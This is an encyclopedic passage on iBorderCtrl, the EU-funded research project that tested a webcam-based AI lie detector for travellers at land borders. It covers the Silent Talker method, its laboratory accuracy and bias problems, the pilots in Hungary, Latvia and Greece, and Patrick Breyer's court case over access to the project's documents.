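# iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded AI lie detector for border crossings

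## The system and its trials in Hungary, Latvia and Greece

iBorderCtrl, short for Intelligent Portable Border Control System, was a research project on automated checks for people who enter the European Union by land. It ran from 1 September 2016 to 31 August 2019, and the EU paid for all of it out of Horizon 2020, its research programme for the years 2014 to 2020. The project became known for one component: an interview by webcam in which a computer-animated border guard put questions to travellers at home, while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. The rest of the system was more ordinary border technology, such as document checks, fingerprint readers and face matching.

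The European Research Executive Agency, which manages such grants for the EU, signed grant agreement 700626 with the project's members on 19 April 2016. The date comes from *Sentenza del Tribunale* (2021), the General Court of the European Union's judgment in a lawsuit over the project's documents. The grant was €4,501,877.50, according to *iBorderCtrl*, a profile of the project by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group.

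Thirteen partners shared the money. European Dynamics, a technology company in Luxembourg, coordinated them. Manchester Metropolitan University supplied the lie detector, which it built on Silent Talker, its own patented method. Leibniz University Hannover worked on the legal and ethical side. The Hungarian National Police, the Latvian State Border Guard and KEMEA, a Greek centre for security studies, brought in the future users, and officers from the three countries told the developers what they needed and later tried out the result. Greece's railway operator took part as well, along with an Athens institute for communication and computer systems. The other five were companies: BioSec from Hungary, Everis from Spain, JAS and ITTI from Poland, and Stremble Ventures from Cyprus. (The lists differ slightly. AlgorithmWatch leaves out European Dynamics and counts the Polish border guard; the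 thirteen contributors to iBorderCtrl's *D7.3 Dissemination and communication plan* (2017) include European Dynamics and no Polish guards.)

REA told the court that the project tested new technologies in "controlled border management scenarios" and did not aim to produce a working system with real customers. But in D4.1, one of the numbered reports, or deliverables, that the partners owed to REA, they wrote that industry was developing iBorderCtrl "with the objective to one day move beyond research outcomes" and on to the market. AlgorithmWatch obtained that report through an access request. Both descriptions can be true of a research prototype, but they suggest different ideas of what a "pilot" at a border would be.

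### From the webcam to the border post

Suppose a woman from outside the EU wants to drive from Serbia into Hungary, and the system works as its designers intended. Before the trip, she opens a web application, consents to the processing of her data and enters her personal details. She uploads her passport, her visa and proof that she can pay for her stay, and she can add tickets, a hotel reservation and information about her car.

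An avatar then appears on the screen to interview the traveller, who answers aloud on her webcam. *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*, a 2019 report by the American news site The Intercept, describes a brown-haired man in a navy blue uniform who asks for the traveller's surname, her citizenship and the purpose of her trip. The designers could adapt the avatar to the traveller's gender and language. In one of their papers, they also planned for it to choose its questions during the interview and to act sceptical when an answer seemed wrong. Meanwhile, the deception detection module measures what the developers called micro-gestures, small movements of the face, eyes and head, and scores the answers as truthful or deceptive. At the end, the traveller receives a QR code.

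At the border she shows the code to a guard, who scans it with a tablet to call up everything from the first stage. The guard takes her fingerprints and scans the pattern of veins in her palm. One tool compares her face with the passport picture and with images from the interview, and another checks whether her documents are genuine. Because she has come by car, there is also a check for people hidden inside it. According to the project's page on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research it funds, the original plan also included a second round of lie detection, in real time, while a human officer questioned the traveller. The Commission's later descriptions of the border stage leave that step out.

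All of these results go into the Risk Based Assessment Tool, a program that sorts travellers by risk. It uses multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods that rate a case on several criteria separately and then combine the ratings into one. By the end of the home stage, the system has a provisional risk level for each traveller, based partly on the lie score. The number of answers the software marked as false can put a person at "medium" or "high" risk. At the border, low-risk travellers get a brief second look and higher-risk travellers get a closer check. The tool then recalculates the risk with the fingerprints, palm scan and face match included, and the guard takes over.

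When critics attacked the lie detector, the developers cited this design in its defence. Brzozowski's *EU Set To Test AI Guards To Protect External Borders* quotes a promotional video in which Keeley Crockett of Manchester Metropolitan University stressed that the system only supplied a risk score and did not decide by itself. George Boultadakis of European Dynamics, the project's coordinator, told a Courthouse News reporter by email that the system was safe because it relied on "the correlated risks from various analyses" and never on one alone (*EU Tests AI Lie Detection at Border Crossings*). The protection this offers depends on how heavily the lie score counted, which is hard to judge from outside because REA withheld D2.2, the deliverable that sets out how each tool works. AlgorithmWatch also calls the scheme prone to automation bias, meaning that a guard who sees "high risk" on a tablet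 may simply trust it.

Travellers could also consent to having their Twitter accounts analysed. A component called External Legacy and Social Interfaces fetched the data. The designers meant the same component to connect iBorderCtrl to the EU's existing border databases, including the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on people and objects, and the Visa Information System. Another program, the Border Control Analytics Tool, searched the accumulated data for patterns that could improve the risk ratings, and managers at the crossing points would get traffic forecasts.

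### What the pilots were

The 2017 communication plan scheduled the pilots for the project's third year, September 2018 to August 2019. In late October 2018 the Commission publicised the project under the headline "Smart lie-detection system to tighten EU's busy borders", and within days the press was telling travellers to expect it. *AI lie detector to question travellers entering EU* (Osborne, 2018) described a six-month trial at four crossings, while *AI Lie Detector?* (Meyer, 2018) described tests on people arriving at airports. *Lie-detectors at the border* (Business Travel News, 2018) reported that the trials had already begun the previous Thursday.

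Much of this was wrong or premature. The system was for land borders (roads, footpaths and railway stations), so the airports were a mistake. The start date looks wrong too. In mid-January 2019, the CORDIS article *AI-controlled checks to boost security and speed up traffic at EU borders* (2019) still described trials at four crossing points as "soon to begin" and said they would last six months. Courthouse News gave nine months. The Intercept, writing while the pilots were under way, expected them to end with the project in August 2019. The November reports probably mistook an announcement for a launch, with the border tests taking place mostly or wholly in 2019.

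The Hungarian National Police planned to run tests at two busy checkpoints, and the project's website singled out the 175-kilometre border with Serbia as a migration hotspot. Greece planned tests with pedestrians, buses, cars, passenger trains and freight trains. Its hotspot was the border with what is now North Macedonia. For Latvia, Brzozowski gives 31 crossing points, including ten seaports and five airports. That must be the country's total rather than a list of test sites if there were only four test sites in all three countries.

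The official record gives few details of the trials. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's closing summary, mentions "extensive piloting tests" in three countries and two phases. Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers evaluated several versions of the complete system and its separate parts, and guards and managers got to know the technology and commented on it. The summary states that the project "validated the basic concept" and mentions "very interesting and promising results of individual modules". It contains no figures and describes no travellers as participants.

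The partners never published how many people took the interview, who they were, how many the software flagged as lying or how often it was right. They also never published whether anyone crossed the border faster, which had been a main purpose of the project. The public deliverables in CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System* are two flyers, a web portal and two yearly reports on communication. Answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, Home Affairs Commissioner Johansson (2020) promised public research reports "later in 2020". More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still had no access to the deliverables on the pilots' scenarios and results.

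Some of the missing figures may not exist. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, a web page by the member of the European Parliament who sued for the documents, reports the Commission's replies to two parliamentary questions. According to the page, the Commission conceded that the project never evaluated what share of respondents the software classed as potential liars, what its error rate was, or whether it erred more often with some groups of people than with others. Breyer is a party to the dispute and this is his summary of the replies, but it is consistent with the official summary. It also fits a problem that Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal scholar, raised with Brzozowski before the tests began. Measuring a lie detector requires knowing who is lying, and people who volunteer for a border experiment mostly have nothing to hide. A pilot with volunteers at a crossing point could show whether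 guards found the tablet handy and how often the software falsely accused people known to be honest, but it could hardly show whether the module caught liars.

### One reporter's score, and who could take part

The best public evidence of how the lie detector performed at a border comes from a single interview. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary, the first journalist to do so by the site's account. She answered every question honestly, but the software marked four of her sixteen answers as false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. The Hungarian policeman who assessed the result said the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She was not told her score at the border, and The Intercept got the result only after filing a data access request under European privacy law.

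One interview cannot give an error rate, and this one mainly shows that a false positive (an honest traveller whom the system marks as lying) occurred under something like field conditions. The system disputed four of her sixteen answers, which was enough to prompt a recommendation for more checks. A simple percentage of truthful answers would have given her 75 out of 100, so the software must have calculated her score of 48 in some other way. If her papers gave no other cause for suspicion, the lie score led to the recommendation more or less by itself, despite what Boultadakis had written about correlated risks. The human part of the design worked in that the police let her go. Biometric Update's *Show documents on public funding for biometric lie detector system* likewise includes a report that officers did not use the system to refuse anyone entry during the pilot. The Intercept worried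 that, in later use, a traveller who was turned away would usually never find out whether the avatar interview had played a part.

REA's account in court is hard to reconcile with this story. Breyer argued that anyone, including competitors, could join the pilot tests and see how the system worked, so little was left to keep secret. REA replied that nobody outside the consortium had taken part, only border guards and project staff. Both positions appear in the General Court of the European Union's *Sitzungsbericht* (2020), the court's summary of the case for the hearing. In June 2020 Breyer sent the judges extracts from websites to rebut REA's claim. REA objected that the extracts came too late and disputed his version of the facts.

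The General Court of the European Union admitted the extracts. It reasoned that REA had first made its claim about border guards and staff in its last written pleading, so Breyer was entitled to answer it with new evidence (paragraphs 42 to 44 of the judgment). This ruling on admissibility did not determine who sat in front of the webcam.

Johansson had told Parliament much the same as REA, saying "the project reported" that the trials in the news were separate tests "involving only staff members of the project". (The Hungarian police and the Latvian border guard were partners, so their officers could count as staff.) The Commission was therefore relaying what the partners had told it. Perhaps they counted only their formal evaluation as the pilot and regarded the reporter's interview as a demonstration. They did let outsiders try the lie detector on other occasions. Intelligent Automation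 Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?* says that "everyone who has a go" will add anonymous data to the project. But most people would not call it staff-only testing when a reporter takes the test while crossing a real border and a real policeman assesses her result. REA's statement looks too broad as a description of everyone who took the interview.

It is also hard to reconcile with the project's own defence on discrimination. The website conceded that lie detection would affect travellers' fundamental rights, but argued that since the test was voluntary, "issues with respect to discrimination, human dignity, etc. therefore cannot occur". This is partly right, since nobody had to take the test and the ordinary border check went ahead in any case, so a volunteer whom the software misjudged risked little more than some extra attention. But consent does not affect whether the software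 misjudges some groups more often than others. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, told The Intercept he was concerned that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. And if REA was right that only guards and project staff took part, the pilots had no ordinary travellers to give consent, and probably too narrow a range of faces to reveal such a bias.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reported that the Greek group Homo Digitalis had petitioned the responsible minister to ask whether anyone had assessed the pilot's impact on data protection and consulted the Greek regulator before it began. The government had not replied when Courthouse News covered the petition in November 2018. The developers told Courthouse News that they had an ethics adviser and acknowledged that using the system for real border checks would require a legal basis that European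 law did not then provide.

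## Silent Talker and the evidence that it could detect lies

The partners published no figures from the pilots, so the evidence for the lie detector comes from laboratory work, nearly all of it by the Manchester group that invented the method. Silent Talker is much older than iBorderCtrl. *Analysis of the behaviuor of a subject* (sic), a US patent application by Al Bandar, McLean and colleagues (2004), described a system that films people, codes their movements and infers whether they are lying, feeling guilty or under stress. The application goes back to a British filing of April 2001.

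The inventors had already tried Silent Talker on 41 volunteers. Each volunteer opened a box containing a pair of spectacles and a ten-pound note, and either pocketed the money or left it there. An interviewer then accused them of taking it, and those who had it denied this. Later everyone did the other task and answered the same questions, so the inventors could compare how each person behaved when lying and when telling the truth. Manchester Metropolitan University announced in an undated press release, *Intelligent lie-detector*, that the system had caught 80 per cent of the liars. It also called the system unbiased and wrote that banks and insurers were interested.

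### How the software scores an answer

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, described the version of Silent Talker they built for iBorderCtrl. A webcam films the traveller at 30 frames a second. In each frame, small neural networks find the face and eyes, and other networks determine their state, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The software tracks how these states change from frame to frame. Each kind of change, such as a blink of the left eye or a reddening of the face, has its own channel.

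The software then summarises all the channels over each one-second slot as a row of 38 numbers, discarding slots in which it cannot find the face and both eyes. *Deception in the Eyes of Deceiver*, a 2021 follow-up by Khan, Crockett and colleagues, lists 16 channels for the eyes, 15 for the face and five for the angle of the head. The other two numbers represent the person's sex and ethnicity.

A final neural network, the classifier, turns each row into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the plain average over its valid slots:

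$$D_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} d_s$$

Here $d_s$ is the score of slot $s$ and $n$ is the number of valid slots. In 2018 an answer counted as truthful if its score was −0.05 or below and as deceptive if it was +0.05 or above. Answers with a score in between or with no valid slots counted as "unknown". The developers set these thresholds by hand using data from their own experiment, and planned to adjust them again after the first runs of the pilot.

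The software also gives the whole interview a score and a verdict, but O'Shea and colleagues give no formula for either. If it simply averages the answers and rescales the result to 0 to 100, the 48 that The Intercept's reporter received would correspond to an average only 0.04 from zero, within the range the 2018 paper classes as unknown for a single answer. This is a guess, but it would explain why someone with twelve "true" answers out of sixteen scored near the middle.

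The developers expected liars to move differently because of the states of mind that go with lying: stress, the mental effort of keeping a story straight, the attempt to control one's own behaviour, and "duping delight", the pleasure of getting away with it. According to Imperial College London's *Artificial intelligence lie detector developed by Imperial alumnus*, O'Shea considers the resulting signs extremely hard to control. However, the software makes little use of this theory. The network learns from examples which combinations of movements went with lying. The developers saw this as a strength because the method does not depend on psychologists being right about any particular gesture, but it also means there is no explanation to examine when the software misjudges someone.

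The press often confused micro-gestures with micro-expressions. A micro-expression is a very brief expression of an emotion such as fear or contempt, and the idea that it betrays liars comes from the American psychologist Paul Ekman. A micro-gesture is smaller and has no meaning of its own, such as an eye going from open to half open. O'Shea and colleagues were dismissive of micro-expressions, and wrote that the research on them was no persuasive reason to use that technique at borders. Some of their critics also missed the distinction. In *The politics of deceptive borders*, a detailed critique from Cardiff University, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) object that researchers typically film micro-expressions at 200 frames a second and that a 30-frame webcam may be too slow, but this objection is weaker against software that looks for half-closed eyes.

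### The study of 32 people

The 2018 study was the developers' main published test of the module before the pilots. Thirty-two volunteers packed a suitcase with clothes and toiletries, then answered 13 questions from an avatar, such as "What is in your case?" and "Where were you born?" Fifteen told the truth about themselves, a real friend or relative, and the suitcase. The other 17 received a false identity with a short life history and an invented relative, and an assistant hid a forbidden item in their perfume box. Depending on the group, the item was a test tube with a pretend biological weapon, soap powder used as fake drugs, or seeds. Some of those given the test tube also watched a video about biological weapons. The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a hidden researcher clicked from one question to the next.

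The developers tested the classifier in two ways. In the first, they pooled everyone's slots, trained the network on 70 per cent of them, used 20 per cent for validation and tested it on the remaining 10. It was right almost 97 per cent of the time, but its training data included other moments from the same people's interviews. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik write that nothing can justify treating this test as a validation, and O'Shea and colleagues explained the problem themselves.

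In the second, more important test, the developers trained the network on 30 participants and tested it on the remaining two, one honest and one lying. They did this nine times, choosing the pair at random each time.

| Run | Honest participant | Correct | Lying participant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man, European | 100% | man, Asian/Arabic | 57% |
| 2 | man, Asian/Arabic | 50% | woman, European | 36% |
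| 3 | man, Asian/Arabic | 50% | woman, European | 100% |
| 4 | man, European | 90% | woman, European | 100% |
| 5 | man, Asian/Arabic | 100% | man, European | 10% |
| 6 | man, European | 72% | man, European | 100% |
| 7 | man, Asian/Arabic | 100% | woman, European | 100% |
| 8 | woman, European | 38% | woman, Asian/Arabic | 100% |
| 9 | man, European | 80% | man, European | 60% |
| Mean | | 75.55% | | 73.66% |

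The "75 per cent accuracy" quoted in the press is an average of nine percentages for honest participants and nine for liars. The developers did not count how many people were classified correctly, so the figure does not mean 24 out of 32, which would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 58 to 87 per cent. O'Shea and colleagues do not say whether each percentage is a share of slots or of answers. Answers seem likelier, since eight of the eighteen results are exactly 100 per cent, which would be strange if each were based on the roughly 2,700 slots that an average participant supplied.

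Accuracy varied widely, with the software right about one liar 10 per cent of the time and about five others every time. A rough 95 per cent interval based on the nine runs is 57 to 94 per cent for honest people and 47 to 100 per cent for liars, so the result for liars alone is compatible with chance. Averaging the honest person's and the liar's scores in each run first gives an interval of about 61 to 89 per cent. The module therefore probably beat chance in this laboratory test, but some participants may have appeared in more than one run, which would make these intervals too narrow.

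O'Shea and colleagues expected that more participants would make the software more accurate on people it had not been trained on. Khan and colleagues tested this with 100 people, half of them lying, and an almost identical suitcase story. In each of ten rounds, they trained the software on 80 people and tested it on the other 20. The neural network, the type of classifier used in 2018, classified 72 per cent of the one-second slots correctly. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, reached 78 per cent. It recognised 72 per cent of the deceptive slots and wrongly marked 16 per cent of the truthful ones as deceptive. The 2018 figures may count answers rather than slots, in which case the two studies are not strictly comparable, but tripling the number of people did not bring the neural network close to the 97 per cent of the flawed test. Khan and colleagues asked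 readers to treat some of their observations as pointers for future work rather than scientific conclusions.

### What 75 per cent would mean at a border

Half the people in these experiments were lying. At a border the base rate, the share of all travellers who are in fact lying, is surely much lower, and that changes what a positive result means. As an illustration, suppose that 100 of 100,000 travellers are lying and that the software is right 75 per cent of the time about liars and honest people alike. It flags 75 liars and 24,975 honest travellers. The chance that a flagged person is lying is then

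$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.001}{0.75 \times 0.001 + 0.25 \times 0.999} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 per cent. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reach the same figure with the 2018 accuracy rates. Even if one traveller in twenty were lying, they calculate, only 13.7 per cent of the flags would be correct, and about a quarter of all travellers would have to be liars before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong.

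The objection is serious, but it does not by itself make the software useless. In the example, a flag triples the odds that someone is lying, and a guard who searched only the flagged quarter of the queue would still reach three quarters of the liars. A flag could therefore be a modest reason to look at one suitcase rather than another, provided the accuracy held up at all, but it is almost worthless as a reason to suspect someone of lying.

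With an error rate of 25 per cent per answer, an honest person who answers 16 questions should expect four false verdicts, the number The Intercept's reporter got. If the errors are independent, only about 1 per cent of honest people (0.75 to the power of 16) will get none. The errors are probably not independent. Three of the nine honest participants in the table had a perfect record, while another had most of her results wrong. This suggests that the software reads some faces well and consistently misreads others, in which case asking more questions would not help the travellers it misreads.

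The developers again replied that a human makes the decision. Khan and colleagues add that immature tools had little influence on the overall risk rating in the iBorderCtrl prototype, and that the system left out results based on poor data. These measures would be a real safeguard, although they don't say how much weight each tool had. How much protection the border guard provides is less certain. *Lie-detection AI could provoke people into making careless accusations, researchers warn* (2024) describes an experiment published in *iScience* in which people, who normally hesitate to call others liars, became much more willing to do so once an AI had made the accusation. The Hungarian policeman who let the reporter go is a counterexample, but he was taking part in a trial.

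### The objections and the developers' replies

Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation at the University of Derby who has advised British police on interviewing, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible" because there is no evidence that facial micro-gestures are an accurate way to measure lying. Most psychologists who study deception would probably agree. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite a 2003 review of 158 supposed signs of lying that found most of them unreliable. One likely reason is that honest people under suspicion also work hard to appear honest.

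The developers answer that they never relied on any one sign. Silent Talker combines dozens of them, and Khan and colleagues argue that the reviews mostly concern differences between groups of human judges, so they reveal little about what a machine can do with many faint signals at once. This is right in principle, since signals that are useless individually can be informative together. But whether Silent Talker can detect lies then depends on how well the combination works on new people, and the developers' evidence for that is the two suitcase experiments.

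Khan and colleagues also claim that the signal is in the eyes, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They ranked the channels with principal component analysis, which finds the measurements that vary most between slots, whether or not the variation is related to lying. Accuracy hardly changed when they dropped the 12 lowest-ranked channels, so those channels were dispensable, but the remaining 24 may have carried information about lying or about something else that separated the two groups. They acknowledge that most psychological research contradicts their claim about the eyes. Yet the entry for *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* in the UK's 2021 assessment of university research presents the paper as confirming that such cues align with the findings of forensic psychologists.

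Because the lies were staged, the two groups may well have differed in something other than honesty. The liars had just memorised a stranger's biography, while the honest participants only had to remember their own lives. A classifier could learn to recognise the effort of reciting and still fail with a smuggler who travels under his own name and lies about one bag. The participants also did not risk arrest. O'Shea and colleagues tried to vary the stakes through four versions of the smuggling task, but with 17 liars there were only about four per version, and they do not report accuracy for each version. The developers can fairly reply that an experimenter needs to know for certain who is lying, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

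An airport trial that its researchers described on The Conversation came closer to real conditions than the Silent Talker experiments did. Mock passengers with prepared cover stories went through real security, having been given £60 and promised another £60 if they got past. Agents trained to question people caught 66 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for agents who watched for suspicious signs. The observers were human, so the result does not refute Silent Talker, but it suggests that analysing the words of an answer is more promising than watching for such signs. The deception detection module ignored those words.

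The developers themselves recognised bias as a problem. The 2018 group had 22 men and ten women, and 22 white Europeans and ten people whom the developers classed as Asian or Arabic. O'Shea and colleagues wrote that the imbalance might affect the results and that they needed more data. The problem may have been worse than they acknowledged, because seven of the ten women were liars, compared with ten of the 22 men, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that the person's sex was one of the 38 inputs. A network trained on such data can improve its score by classifying women as liars more often than men.

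The nine runs fit that suspicion well. On average, the software correctly identified lying women 87 per cent of the time and lying men 57 per cent, and its worst result for an honest participant was for the only honest woman tested. This is far too little data to prove anything, but the pattern would have been worth checking before the pilots.

The developers later looked into sex differences. According to Khan and colleagues' summary, *Automated deception detection of males and females from non-verbal facial micro-gestures* (Crockett, O'Shea and Khan, 2020) found that the cues from men and women were similar but not identical, and that a classifier made for one sex worked better than a combined one. The developers did not regard this as conclusive. The group of 100 was much better balanced, with 40 women and 48 Asian or Arabic participants, but Khan and colleagues did not set out to compare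 error rates between groups.

Nobody outside the group has published a replication of the results, and some of the people reporting them had an interest in the outcome. O'Shea is first author of the 2018 study and an inventor on the patent application. O'Shea and colleagues cite the website of a company, Silent Talker Ltd, and call the method "patented", but include no statement of interests. This makes an outside test more important, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong. They also published the table that lets others see how shaky the average is. Khan and colleagues attribute the scarcity of public data to privacy law and the need for consent, which is reasonable for videos of faces. But they also describe their rows of numbers as truly anonymous, and if so, privacy need not stop other researchers from at least checking the classification.

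The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, who reviewed AI lie detection in 2024, told politicians in a University of Würzburg press release that the technology must meet strict research standards before real-life use. They cite the polygraph, which has been very hard to get rid of despite growing evidence against it. The iBorderCtrl partners have not published the results of their tests, which weakens the possible defence that a research project is the right place for such testing.

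Several academics went further and called the technology pseudoscience. That is a fair description of the marketing. The university's press release attributed 93 per cent of human communication to non-verbal behaviour, and the project's website promised "biomarkers of deceit", a term that suggests medical signs which doctors can measure accurately and reproducibly. The 2018 paper is better, because it sets out a hypothesis that could have failed, reports the bad runs along with the good ones and acknowledges that the group was too small. It reads as an ordinary, weak pilot study, and it was a mistake to take the technology to a border on that basis.

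### Newer results

AI has changed a great deal since 2018, and a modern system might find patterns that Silent Talker missed, but newer studies do not yet show that it can. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, judge whether people were lying in 12 studies. Its best result was 57.7 per cent, on statements about feelings towards friends. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, the model recognised 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truths. A border system with those rates would accuse about four in five honest travellers. However, the model was already modest when the study appeared, is now several generations old, and was not trained specifically to detect lies, so the study is weak evidence of the best that AI could do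 in 2026.

In contrast, an undated University of Sharjah press release, *AI best suited to catch liars*, reports that convolutional neural networks, which are often used for images, detect deception better than conventional methods without machine learning. Even if that is true, it may not help at a border, because older lie detectors are easy to outperform. Changing the verdict on iBorderCtrl's approach would take an independent test on people the software has never seen, with real stakes, few liars and separate error rates for different groups. None of these newer results comes from such a test.

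## Patrick Breyer's lawsuit for the project's documents

D 1.2, one of the reports the partners had to submit to REA, deals with profiling, stigmatisation, and the false positives and false negatives that the lie detector could produce. On 5 November 2018, Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist from the Pirate Party, asked the European Commission for D 1.2, other project reports, and the papers on the project's authorisation. ARTICLE 19's *EU*, a 2023 statement by the free-expression organisation, calls him a member of the European Parliament at that date, but he did not take his seat until July 2019, after he had sued.

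The Commission passed the request to REA, which refused most of it on 23 November 2018. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, an applicant can ask for a review before going to court. Breyer asked for one on 26 November and agreed that REA could black out people's names. On 17 January 2019 REA released a little more and refused the rest, citing the partners' commercial interests. Breyer sued on 15 March 2019. He formally named the Commission as the defendant, but after it objected, the General Court treated REA as the defendant.

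Breyer won part of the case on 15 December 2021 (T-158/19). He appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled against him on 7 September 2023 (C-135/22 P).

### What REA had to show

Under the regulation, applicants need not give a reason for requesting a document. To use the commercial interests exception, REA had to show that a document contained commercially sensitive information and that releasing it would actually harm one of the partners. A hypothetical risk was not enough. If only some passages were sensitive, REA had to black them out and release the rest. It had to release even sensitive passages if there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, but Breyer had to prove that interest.

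REA argued against releasing the reports because the grant agreement marked nearly all of them as confidential. It feared that researchers would stop taking part in EU projects if outsiders could get such reports anyway. The EU General Court rejected this argument in *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021). A confidentiality marking is a sign that the content may be sensitive, but it does not justify a refusal by itself, and REA still had to check each document (paragraph 71).

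The judges also rejected Breyer's broad arguments that the access law overrode the grant agreement and that universities have no commercial interests to protect. They held that REA could take the confidentiality marking into account and that universities can have such interests. AlgorithmWatch quotes Breyer as objecting that the Manchester scientists sell Silent Talker through a company, an objection that rather undermines his argument about universities.

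### Document by document

The judges ordered REA to give them the complete reports, which they read without showing them to Breyer. They then examined the refusals one at a time.

| Document | REA in January 2019 | General Court in December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the project's authorisation | no decision | REA must decide |
| D 1.1, D 1.2, D 2.3: ethics and legal reports | refused | refusal too broad |
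| D 1.3: appointment of the ethics adviser | refused | refusal unjustified |
| D 2.1: requirements analysis | refused | refusal too broad |
| D 2.2: system architecture | refused | refusal too broad |
| D 3.1: data collection devices | partly released | blacked out too much |
| D 7.3, D 7.8: communication plans | partly released | blacked out too much |
| D 8.1: quality management plan | refused | refusal upheld |
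| D 8.3, D 8.4, D 8.5, D 8.7: progress and annual reports | refused | refusal upheld |

Breyer's clearest win was over the authorisation papers, which REA had overlooked. REA argued that he should have listed them again in his second application. The judges replied that he had never withdrawn that part of his request, and that REA had to examine the whole request.

REA also misdescribed D 1.3. It refused access on the grounds that the document assessed the project's tools, but the document contained the ethics adviser's CV and letter of acceptance. In court, REA argued instead that it was protecting the adviser's independence and commercial interests. However, REA had cited only the partners' interests in its decision, and the adviser did not work for any of them.

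The progress reports cover the first 6, 12, 18 and 24 months of the project. They describe who did what, how the partners measured their progress and which techniques they planned to use. The EU General Court regarded all of this as know-how, so Breyer, in contrast to the other documents, got no part of these reports.

Even where Breyer won, the judges only annulled REA's refusals and left it to decide again, in line with their reasoning, which pages to publish.

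### The ethics and legal reports

The judges' handling of D 1.1, D 1.2 and D 2.3 shows most clearly how they separated public from secret information. D 1.1 is the ethics adviser's first report, and D 2.3 is a legal review by one of the participating universities. According to the General Court of the European Union's summary for the hearing, Breyer argued that the ethical risks of a technology are not a trade secret. He also cited the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, who recommended publishing human rights assessments of AI before using it. REA replied that these reports were tailored to iBorderCtrl and that releasing them could damage the partners' reputations.

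The judges found that REA had been wrong to withhold the general parts of the reports. These parts described EU border policy, data protection law, fundamental rights and the questions that any automated lie detector or risk score would raise, and they relied partly on public websites. A compilation of public information can be commercially valuable if it leads to new scientific conclusions or an innovative strategy, but REA had not shown that this one did. The judges also rejected the argument about reputation, because anyone could tell from the project's own website that such a system raises legal and ethical concerns.

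However, REA could withhold the assessment of iBorderCtrl's own tools, including how each component was supposed to comply with the law, the analysis of false positives and false negatives, and the project's risks and the measures against them. The judges said these passages referred to the partners' techniques and strategies or would help a competitor work them out (paragraphs 114 to 117).

This reading of the exception is coherent but awkward, because REA can withhold more of an ethics report the more closely the report deals with the actual product. A general discussion of whether lie detectors stigmatise people is public, but the partners' assessment of whether their own detector would do so is secret. A competitor could use the description of a technical safeguard, but it is less clear what it would gain from reading that the software might accuse honest travellers. The judges did not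 discuss the two separately.

### The blacked-out communication plan

D 7.3, the 2017 communication plan, led to a side dispute because REA had released it with some passages blacked out. On 23 March 2021, several weeks after the hearing, Breyer sent the court a copy from which he had removed the redactions. An IT expert had helped him, according to AlgorithmWatch. He also put the full text on his website.

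Patrick Breyer's press release about the discovery, *Big brother „video lie detector*, describes the hidden passages as plans to lobby for the new legislation the system would need before deployment. AlgorithmWatch, citing a report in Wired Italia, writes of a covert lobbying effort that used relationships with the media.

The judges found that REA could withhold some of the blacked-out text, which set out a strategy for approaching possible business partners. The rest was about promoting the project to other audiences (Breyer mentioned public institutions and elected politicians), and REA had not explained why this was more sensitive than similar passages it had released.

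The developers had already acknowledged to Courthouse News that a new law was needed. But the public had good reason to want to read those passages, because the plan was to campaign for such a law as part of a publicly funded research project. That plan also fits badly with the Commission's public position, quoted by Breyer, that iBorderCtrl "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system".

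The judges reopened the proceedings so that REA could respond to Breyer's uncovered copy of D 7.3, then held that the copy had no bearing on whether the redactions were lawful. They could still rule on the redactions because REA itself had not released the text. However, they criticised Breyer for bypassing the access procedure instead of waiting for their decision, and therefore ordered him to pay both sides' costs for the exchange about D 7.3. REA had to pay its own costs and half of Breyer's for the main case.

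### Why the public interest did not prevail

Breyer needed to show an overriding public interest to obtain anything that REA could withhold as commercially sensitive. He argued that taxpayers had paid for the research, scientists needed to test it, the media were interested, and the technology threatened fundamental rights. He added that democratic debate required information, and that public money should not fund research on a technology that would be illegal to use.

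The EU General Court found that Breyer had not shown that Horizon 2020's existing arrangements for sharing results were inadequate (paragraphs 192 to 203). The partners had to make their results public, for example in scientific papers, and supply summaries for REA to publish. EU institutions and member states could also obtain information about the results.

The judges noted that the programme's rules required the partners to respect fundamental rights, that the project included ethical assessments, and that iBorderCtrl was only research. Breyer had not claimed that the pilots violated anyone's rights, so his concern was about future use, and the published results would allow people to discuss that. The judges added that transparency carries less weight in administrative work, such as managing a grant, than in lawmaking.

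EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* presented the judgment as support for Breyer and cited paragraph 200. In that paragraph, the judges accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such surveillance technology is desirable and whether public money should pay for it. EDRi left out that they also held, in the same paragraph, that the published results would be enough for that debate.

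This reasoning was weak because it depended on the results being published. EU courts judge a decision on the facts at the time the authority took it, and in January 2019 the project was still running, so it was reasonable to expect publications later. Breyer could hardly have proved in advance that they would be inadequate. By the time of the judgment, the project had been over for more than two years and the partners had still not published the pilot results, so the public lacked the information that was supposed to make releasing the secret reports unnecessary.

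### The appeal

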